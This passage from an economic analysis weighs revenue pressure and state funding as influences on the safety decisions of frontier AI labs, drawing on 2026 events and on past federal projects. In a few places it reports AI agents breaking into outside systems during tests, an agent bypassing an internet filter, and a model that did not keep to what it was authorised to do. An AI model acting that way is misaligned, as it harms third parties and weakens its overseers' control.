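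The effects are also modest. If a lab had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and financial pressure raised it by the 12% that Caskey and Ozel found for injuries, the chance would become 1.12%. But these averages come mostly from companies that stayed in business. They may be a poor guide to a lab that has one launch left before it runs out of money, as in the worked example. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in that position at the end of 2026, although a price war could bring either much closer to it.

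Anthropic's mix of investors offers some protection. Anyone who held all of a lab's shares and all of its debt would compare 90 with 76 and want the careful plan. Amazon and Google are closer to that position than ordinary shareholders are, because they are also suppliers. They would have good reason to oppose a launch that might leave Anthropic unable to pay them, although the founders control most of the votes. They would have much less reason to object if a launch endangered the public but was profitable for Anthropic's shareholders and creditors.

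### What happens to a failed lab

No frontier lab has gone bankrupt yet, so nobody knows exactly what would happen if one did. Its chips, staff and models would still exist, and other labs would be the obvious buyers.

A supplier loses money every month that its chips sit idle, so it would look for another tenant, as the developer at Abilene did. Researchers could join a rival within weeks. Creditors would want the models sold to the highest bidder, and the models would be worth most to a company that already had the computers to run them.

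If Anthropic had closed at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind had taken over all its computing power, DeepMind's computing power would have increased by 75%, or about five months of growth at OpenAI's pace, by Epoch AI's estimates. The industry would have had no more chips, but one of its largest labs could have trained a bigger model sooner.

The buyer would have an obvious use for engineers who know how to train large models, but it might have less interest in keeping a second safety team. On the other hand, the remaining labs would have one fewer competitor and might feel less need to hurry.

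Whether the industry slowed down would depend largely on why the lab had failed. If its customers had left for a rival, the rival would have the revenue to take on the failed lab's chips and staff. If demand for AI had been disappointing across the industry, the other labs would already have more computing capacity than they could pay for. Lenders who had lost money on one lab would charge the others more, and Broadcom would have to pay out on its guarantees. Suppliers would cut their orders for new chips, and scaling would slow across the industry a year or so later.

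The government could also take over a failing lab, as Schneier and Sanders propose. If it waited for bankruptcy, it could take on the staff and models without the old debts. It would then be in the position of the debt-free owner who prefers the careful plan. If it rescued the company with its shareholders and debts in place, it would pay more, and the shareholders could gamble again.

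## Revenue pressure and safety decisions at today's labs

Claim A requires only that the need for revenue makes a solvent lab less careful than it would otherwise be. It could therefore apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, even though neither was close to default in 2026 and so neither had reason to risk the company on a single launch. Both companies made several safety decisions in 2025 and 2026 that outsiders can check against the claim.

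### How a bill could lead to a shortcut

Anthropic needs rapid revenue growth to pay for the computing it has ordered, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights a risk from the prospectus that slow growth could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements.

Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its revenue rose 88% in February 2026 but only 4% in September, according to calculations by Henry Blodget, a former stock analyst, reported in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Growth of 4% a month still compounds to about 60% a year. If revenue kept growing at that pace from October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would take in a total of a little over $1 trillion by the end of 2030, while about $447.5 billion of its commitments would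 fall due. Its finances would come under serious strain only if growth stopped or revenue fell.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to keep releasing better models to keep growing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The article doesn't make clear whether that figure comes from the filing, so it deserves some caution. It is plausible, though, because Anthropic replaces its models every few months and most customers move to the new ones.

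The figure probably overstates how much Anthropic would lose without new models, because some customers would have bought the older ones instead. But older models lose their value quickly. Free, downloadable models are only about four months behind the best paid ones, according to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Şafak. Prices are also falling. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July. At the lower price, Anthropic has to sell 25% more to earn the same amount.

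A delay therefore costs money. Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an analyst at GF Securities expected the company's annual revenue rate to rise from $81 billion at the end of October to $89.1 billion by December, an increase of about $4 billion a month. If a safety delay put off all of this growth by six weeks, Anthropic would lose very roughly $6 billion over a year, or about 7% of its revenue.

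The true cost could be higher if customers left for a rival and stayed there, or much lower because Anthropic would keep releasing other models during the delay. Either way, Anthropic could afford it. In the first half of 2026, it earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash, which was more than its operating loss (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). A lab with $5 billion left in the bank might not survive the same delay.

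Money and safety conflict more directly when Anthropic's customers break its rules. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when investigations take longer. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

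Some of the violations may have been harmless, and banning customers on suspicion would catch some innocent ones. But without this revenue and with the same costs, the company's operating loss for the nine months would have more than doubled. A lab that didn't depend on sales would have no financial reason to keep such customers.

### Shorter tests and a weaker pledge

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

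The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of care, since automated tests can finish in an afternoon what once took a team a week. Automation helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which apparently took two months with GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the hurry to pressure to stay ahead of competitors, but its article doesn't distinguish between fear of losing customers and other reasons OpenAI's leaders may have had for wanting to be first.

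Anthropic's motive for dropping its pause pledge is easier to judge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

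By Blodget's count, Anthropic's revenue nearly doubled that month, so the company was hardly short of customers when it weakened the pledge. Fast growth may have made a pause look more expensive, because the company had more to lose. But the exception Anthropic wrote is about a competitor's progress, so fear of falling behind explains it better than a shortage of money does. A state lab worried about China could have written the same exception.

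In the same month, Anthropic began holding back Mythos, then its most powerful model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back until June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic lost, but its revenue still rose about 145% in the second quarter because customers were buying its other models. A lab with one very successful product can hold back another at little risk to itself, which is roughly what we would expect if Claim A were true.

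### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

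On 20 September an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

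A few days later, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, it hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The costs of these decisions are uncertain. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and in 2025 it used roughly half its computing for research. At that share, two weeks of research computing would cost about $1 billion. The August pause probably wasted much less, because it stopped only some of the training. Shelving a finished model may have cost more, since OpenAI had already paid to train it and could no longer sell it on schedule.

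These cases fit poorly with Claim A's first premise. OpenAI was burning cash at a rate of $45 billion a year and needed new sales more than Anthropic did, but it still shelved a product. It did have another product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing only in early September.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to be careful, since a second break-in could have driven away business customers and brought stricter regulation. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that investors should ask what "model misbehavior" means for the labs' ability to grow. When an accident is public and customers know who caused it, a lab that depends on revenue has some reason to prevent the next one. That reason is much weaker for dangers customers can't see, such as a stolen model or an untested ability that nobody has yet misused.

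Anthropic also had accidents. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company blamed a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. It then suspended some cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises, the Indian Express reports.

### The delay of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, would begin in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's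 behaviour fits human values and intentions). He said the delay would be longer if the work wasn't good enough by January.

The company also diverted technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had already moved dozens and was moving more than 100 others. The second group is about 2% of its workforce, but it includes several senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to develop a better one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

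Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, Anthropic loses as much progress in six weeks of delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks in 2025.

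Tech Trenches is sceptical. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its models from theft. The two delays are probably the same. Nobody outside the company knows the original date or will see the training start. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in money now: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

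Anthropic probably did move the date, as Tech Trenches accepts, because inventing a delay in its prospectus would have risked lawsuits. The point about products is harder to answer, because a model that starts training in January will earn nothing until later in 2027, so the delay didn't affect Anthropic's sales in the months around its listing. The delay is better evidence that a rich lab will give up future revenue than that a lab will give up revenue it needs now.

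Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also writes that caution can help with recruiting. Some researchers chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and rival labs became more interested in that practice once they heard why they had lost a candidate. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

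### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the 30 November announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, the opposite of what we would expect if investors punish caution. Based on the market value given a few days later in CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*, the rise was worth about $200 billion.

Taken at face value, this is evidence against Claim A's view that shareholders are impatient. Investors may have thought that better security made an expensive theft less likely, or that a company willing to wait must be confident of its lead. The result is also consistent with the listing itself, in which buyers paid more per share than Anthropic had first proposed, even though the prospectus disclosed a training delay.

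To learn how investors judged an announcement, economists compare the share price just before and just after it. They subtract the movement of the whole market and check whether the remaining change is large compared with the share's usual daily swings. The method works best on days with little other news, so it is very poorly suited to 30 November.

Over the weekend, people in the industry had also spread rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, Nolan reports, although some experts thought the claims exaggerated. That Monday, Anthropic published four papers describing theoretical attacks on two widely used cryptographic algorithms. Its shares reached a new record on Thursday, when shares in three cybersecurity companies also rose by about 13% each. Analysts saw commercial value in the research, according to CoinGape. Many of Monday's buyers may therefore have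 been paying for a technical breakthrough.

Index funds, which hold every share in a published list, were buying too. MSCI, which compiles several of these lists, added Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The shares had opened only about 7% higher, so more than half of the day's rise came later. But MSCI had announced the change well in advance, so other traders could have bought early. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined another index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The forecast of $89.1 billion in annual revenue was also circulating.

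Large swings were normal for this share anyway. It opened above $110 on its first day and fell to around $73 within days, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

If the delay had lowered the price by 3% and everything else had raised it by 19.5%, the shares would still have risen 15.9%, as they did. A 3% fall would have been a strong reaction. If the delay cost $6 billion of revenue for each year that Anthropic lagged behind its original plan, each year's loss would be about half a percent of the company's value that morning, and the lost profit would be smaller. Nobody could detect an effect of that size on a day when the shares moved so much.

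The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw a six-week delay as a disaster. A better test would cover several delays, announced by labs with different finances on days without other news. The most useful case would be a delay at a lab that needed to raise money that month.

### What shareholders can do about a delay

Even if the shares had fallen 16%, shareholders would have had little power to make Anthropic start training sooner. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and Zvi notes that this percentage stays the same even if Anthropic issues more shares to the public. They can therefore win any ordinary vote if they agree among themselves.

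Shareholders can't easily replace the board either. Anthropic says the trust that chooses most of its directors should consist of people with no financial interest in the company. Google and Amazon hold shares that usually carry no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose.

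These rules would protect a reckless decision as well as a cautious one. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them, and thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. The safeguard against impatient investors is therefore mostly the judgement of the founders, who are large shareholders themselves.

A low share price could still influence them. Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and employees who own shares would be poorer. But an investor who dislikes a delay can do little more than sell.

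The founders can outvote a shareholder who wants a quicker launch, but their votes don't help them with customers or suppliers, and they still have to pay their computing bills. So founder control removes much of the pressure that shareholders might apply but leaves revenue pressure in place. It also weakens the restraint that Claim B relies on, because shareholders who thought Anthropic was ordering too many chips couldn't outvote the founders either.

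### Revenue pressure or rivalry

Public funding could free a lab from the need to sell, but the lab would still have rivals. People often confuse these two pressures because a rival's better model also draws customers away. A lab with large debts would still hurry to sell its next model even if it had no competitors. But if a lab's leaders feared what a competitor three months behind would do with the technology, they might hurry just as much even if the lab didn't need revenue.

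Amodei gives reasons of the second kind for not stopping altogether. He argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to ABC News. His September essay called for American labs to agree on a slower pace, as long as China didn't overtake them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expects some forms of agreement to need government help because of legal obstacles.

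Anthropic's prospectus mixes revenue pressure with competitive pressure. The company plans to have its models help build their successors, which Zvi reads as a way to keep up with rivals. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that this plan could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. A state lab might adopt the same plan out of fear of China, even without a profit motive.

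Merging the American labs would change this calculation more than public money would. Amodei thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese labs. If an American lab leads its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. If all the American labs merged and China were six to twelve months behind, the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter. The merged lab could delay longer before losing its lead because it would have no domestic rivals, whether its funding was public or private, but a state lab that still competed with private American labs would not have this advantage.

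A government might not use the extra time. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

The table sorts the labs' decisions by the pressure that best explains them.

| Decision | Does revenue pressure explain it? | Does rivalry explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing, 2025 | Possibly | Possibly |
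| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Weakly | Yes |
| Anthropic keeps earning from customers under investigation, 2026 | Yes | Weakly |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | No | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, August and September 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No | No |

In the last three cases, the labs accepted a cost that both pressures should have discouraged. These cases don't prove that the pressures are weak, because labs announce their delays but rarely their shortcuts. The public learned about OpenAI's shorter tests only because people spoke to a newspaper.

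Of the decisions that reduced safety, Anthropic's treatment of customers who break its rules is the most clearly about money, and public funding would probably change it. The weaker pause pledge could matter far more in a crisis, but public funding would do little to strengthen it while a serious rival remained.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits neither category, because the pressure came from the government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Financial Express.

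Government contracts brought in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so revenue from other customers kept funding the company while it fought the case. A state lab would have no such customers. If its director refused the same request, the government could replace the director or cut the lab's appropriation.

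## Hard state budgets and soft private ones

Congress has cut or cancelled large technical projects before, so a threat to cut a state lab's appropriation would be credible. Some public programmes have had less secure funding than Anthropic has now, and some private companies have borrowed cheaply because lenders expected the government to rescue them. These are counterexamples to Claim B's assumption that public money is soft and private money is hard.

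### How a federal programme gets its money

An American agency starts planning its budget about 18 months before the money arrives, so a state lab would have to start drafting its request in the spring of 2027 to receive money in October 2028.

1. The department that oversees the lab reviews the draft and sends it to the White House budget office in the autumn. Either can reduce it.
2. The President sends a budget to Congress, normally in February. Congress can ignore it.
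3. Committees in the House and the Senate write bills that set a sum for each programme. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it.
4. The budget office releases the money in instalments. The lab signs contracts, and the Treasury pays the bills as they fall due.

Someone can stop the project at every step. If Congress hasn't agreed on a budget by October, it usually passes a temporary law that continues last year's rate of spending and forbids new projects. A lab that had planned to buy four times as many chips would have to wait. A President can also ask Congress to take back money it has already approved, and the Trump administration has sometimes withheld money without waiting for Congress to answer.

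This is slow by the standards of AI. If OpenAI's computing capacity kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase eightfold between the first draft and the first payment. Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did in March 2020, when it approved about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks.

The most important limit is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or promise more than Congress has appropriated. Agencies usually pay for long projects a year at a time and keep the right to cancel. Unless Congress made an exception, as it does for multi-year warship contracts, a state lab couldn't sign anything like Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon, so it would have a harder budget for chips than Anthropic does.

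### Hard within a year, soft over a decade

A strict annual spending limit doesn't stop a project's total cost from growing. Suppose a lab plans a $10 billion data centre and asks for $2 billion a year for five years. Each year, $500 million would maintain the staff and site, and $1.5 billion would pay for construction. If Congress appropriates only $1.5 billion a year, $1 billion is left for construction. The project then takes seven and a half years and costs $11.25 billion, 12.5% more than planned, even though the lab never spends more than Congress allowed.

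AIP (1994), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, summarised a Congressional Research Service study of 30 large federal science projects. Many of the overruns arose because Congress had appropriated less than the project needed to stay on schedule. Every cancelled project had seen its estimated cost rise significantly. But some projects survived such increases, so rising costs can't be the whole reason for cancellation.

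The space station is the clearest example of a state project that survived its cost overruns. NASA estimated in 1984 that the station would cost $8 billion. After nine years of redesigns, the agency had spent roughly that much and launched no part of the station. In June 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling it, but Congress kept funding it, and the first part reached orbit in 1998. NASA had to stay within its appropriation each year, but the total cost still grew to many times the first estimate.

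### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had the softest budget of the three programmes that people most often compare with a national AI project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports an initial cost estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much, although that figure covers two more years.

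Few members of Congress knew they were paying for the Manhattan Project, because its funding was part of the army's budget. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check".

The money also let the project try two routes to a bomb at once, enriched uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which would work, and in wartime a year's delay seemed worse than paying for a second factory. Qian and Xu's theory predicts that a central funder will run fewer experiments in parallel, so this case is evidence against it.

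Even so, officials worried about being held to account. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no certainty of success, and that a failure would bring investigations. Secrecy had postponed Congress's judgement, but Byrnes's warning shows that the prospect of it could still put pressure on a project. Because the money had already been spent, the pressure was to produce a bomb.

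### Apollo

In 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, Congress agreed to fund a Moon landing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion in its peak year, fiscal 1966, and $19.4 billion in all. Its peak-year funding was 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho's estimate is twice that, possibly because it includes more of NASA's spending. At 0.4% of GDP, an AI budget in 2025 would have been about $122 billion.

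NASA's budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing. Some of the decline was natural, because NASA had paid for most of the rockets' development by then, but the later cuts went further. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, although it had already built much of the hardware. Cancelling two of them saved only about $40 million that year.

The benefit of continuing had fallen along with the remaining cost, so this doesn't contradict the theory of refinancing, in which a funder finishes a project because little remains to pay. Americans had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon in July 1969, and a seventh landing would have brought back more rock at some risk to the crew. Apollo's budget was soft until the program reached its goal, then hardened within about a year.

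### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the Energy Department began building in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The department first estimated the cost at about $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had reached about $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project that October. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug some 23 kilometres of tunnel.

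If the first estimate had been right, Congress would have needed only $2.4 billion more to finish the project. Instead it needed another $9 billion, several times what the whole country had already spent. Rising costs had removed most of the advantage a half-built project normally has.

The government could afford the collider, which took about 0.04% of federal spending in its last full year. The decision to cancel it depended more on who stood to lose. About half the states had offered sites, and many of their representatives supported the project while their states could still win it. They had much less reason to after the Energy Department chose Texas in 1988. By the time Congress canceled it, the Soviet Union had also collapsed, foreign governments had contributed little, and many new members had promised voters a smaller deficit.

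In one week of June 1993, the House saved the space station by one vote and voted for the first time that year to end the collider. Both projects were over budget, but NASA had spread the station's contracts across many more states than the collider's, which may well have won it the deciding vote.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | about $2 billion |
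| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | about 0.04% |
| Could Congress follow the money? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Rival that voters feared | Germany and Japan | Soviet Union | None |
| Jobs | A few secret sites | Many states | Mostly Texas |
| Result | Completed | Reached the Moon, then lost three landings | Cancelled |

### Which conditions an AI project would share

A state AI lab would have China as a rival that voters and politicians take seriously. Foreign competition can help even a much smaller project. The Congressional Research Service considered the $293 million B-Factory accelerator very important because of "intense international competition", according to AIP's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994).

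A state AI lab would have a less clear endpoint than Apollo, which had one goal. Congress lost interest once NASA reached it. If the lab's aim were to stay ahead of China, each new model would be a reason to fund the next one, so the budget could stay soft for as long as the race lasted.

If the aim were cheap and useful AI, the project would look more like the energy research of the 1970s. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance plants that private companies thought too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheaper. Free AI models are only a few months behind the best ones that users pay for, so a legislator might ask why the government was paying for something that anyone could soon download.

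Hiding the whole budget would be hard. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending, which would now be about $70 billion, roughly as much as the national intelligence budget. A large data centre is also visible from the air. Officials could more easily hide what the lab had found. If they did, Congress would know what it was paying but have trouble judging whether the research was dangerous.

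Jobs would protect an AI project less than they protected NASA. Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards, and some local residents oppose them. Chip factories and power plants would add supporters elsewhere. An AI project would probably be hard to cancel while there were fears that China was close behind, and much easier to cancel if those fears faded or costs rose as the collider's did.

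### Idle data centres in China

China's local governments have spent public money on AI computing before demand was proven. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, local authorities, state companies and private investors announced more than 500 data-centre projects. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many centres in western China were running at 20% to 30% of capacity. Neither figure comes from an audit, and growing demand for AI may have filled some of the centres since.

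Local officials wanted investment that would count towards their growth targets, and some private partners seem to have been more interested in cheap land and electricity than in renting out chips. This closely resembles what Kornai called investment hunger. Many centres were also too far from customers, or had chips suited to training models when customers mostly wanted chips for running them.

Idle capacity doesn't prove that a budget is soft. American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, with private money. Many of them then went bankrupt, whereas in China the central government had to step in, reviewing new projects and planning a network to sell the spare capacity. According to Reuters, developers or officials cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, so there were limits to how soft Chinese budgets were.

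All this building did little for the country's leading labs. The chips were of several kinds and spread across many places, so no lab could have used them together for one very large training run. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that most worried American investors in early 2025, belonged to a private hedge fund. So the Chinese case supports Claim B's prediction that officials will overbuild, but gives little support to the conclusion that a publicly funded frontier lab would scale faster. A national government that put all its chips in one place might do better.

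### OpenAI's remarks about a backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised the possibility of the government backing loans for data centres, an arrangement often called a backstop. The company soon withdrew the idea. According to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, Altman said OpenAI didn't want federal loan guarantees, and Friar said it wasn't seeking help with its own commitments. Altman acknowledged that the company had discussed guarantees with officials, but for chip factories, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. Those guarantees might still have helped OpenAI indirectly by making chips cheaper.

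David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout. He argued that if one lab failed, others would take its place.

That argument is good if a lab fails alone, but much weaker if demand for AI collapses and several companies fail together. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt. A government might refuse to save one lab but still save the lenders, or the company that supplies everyone's chips.

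In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, explained the rescue of large banks by saying that a disorderly failure would have cost the wider economy much more than preventing it. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) quotes him in discussing Nvidia, which made up about 8% of the main American share index in October 2026. In November, after the company had lost $1.5 trillion in market value, Trump pressed its board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The shares recovered much of the loss. This suggests that a fall in AI shares can quickly prompt the President to intervene, although it wasn't a financial rescue, since Nvidia was never short of cash and the government paid nothing.

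### What a government stake would change

By October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or rights to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest stake was in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion of unpaid federal awards into 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion.

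Intel gave up shares to get money that Congress had intended it to receive without giving up any. Intel's board learned from papers, since made public in a lawsuit, that a government lawyer had warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, also reports that the papers urged directors to consider the benefits of a friendly administration, including help with finding customers. Such help softens a company's budget even if the government provides no cash.

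The government can also buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. This protects American production, but it also makes it more expensive for Intel to part with factories that lose money. That could keep them open, much as a ministry might keep a steelworks open.

OpenAI's proposal came from the company itself, which in mid-2026 discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, then worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted other American AI developers to do the same. The shares would go into a public fund that might pay dividends to citizens, though SAN reports that creating it would probably require an act of Congress. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI would donate the shares, so it would get no cash for them.

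Anthropic hadn't discussed a government stake with the White House by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In October it promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that the company, rather than the government, will own. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in both labs, he said "I might", CoinGape reported.

A small stake would give the government only a weak financial reason to rescue a lab. Suppose a rescue cost $100 billion and raised the lab's value by $150 billion. A 5% stake would rise in value by $7.5 billion, and the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants would rise by $75 billion. With the larger stake, a fairly modest benefit to the rest of the economy would justify the rescue. Lenders may still take a small stake as a sign that the government favours the lab.

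### How an expected rescue cheapens borrowing

A lender charges for the risk that it won't get its money back. Suppose safe government bonds pay 4%, and a lab that wants a one-year loan has a 10% chance of defaulting. Lenders would recover 40 cents on each dollar lent if it defaulted. They would have to charge the lab about 11.1% interest to earn the same 4% on average.

Suppose lenders think the government would pay them in full in half of those defaults. They can then charge about 7.4% and expect the same return. On $50 billion of debt, the lab saves about $1.9 billion in interest for the year.

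The government hasn't promised or spent anything, so the saving doesn't appear in any budget. But taxpayers now face a 5% chance of a bad year in which they have to pay about $34 billion, an average cost of $1.7 billion. The lab saves the same amount on average, because it pays the interest only in the 90% of cases where it stays solvent, and its shareholders keep the saving in those cases.

Cheaper borrowing also increases scaling. A data centre expected to return 9% a year is worth building with money borrowed at 7.4%, but not at 11.1%. So an expected rescue can loosen capital-market discipline at a private lab, which is what supporters of Claim B fear from a state lab. The private lab would still have to sell its products, so it would keep the revenue pressure that worries supporters of Claim A.

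Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies that bought home loans, are a well-known precedent. For decades they borrowed at close to the government's own rates, although the government didn't legally guarantee their debts. In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that investors' belief in a rescue lowered the companies' borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points. The government took them over in 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion. Lenders got their money back, while shareholders lost nearly everything. The companies later paid the Treasury more than it had put in, so a rescue doesn't always end in a public loss, but taxpayers had carried the risk for years without charging for it.

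### Whether lenders expect a rescue

So far the prices of AI debt suggest lenders don't count on a bailout, at least for weaker companies. CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI labs, owes about $50 billion. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the yearly cost of insuring its debt had risen to about 13% of the sum insured. If lenders expected to recover 40% after a default, that price would imply very roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. Anthropic's lenders also charged more for the debt that Broadcom hadn't guaranteed.

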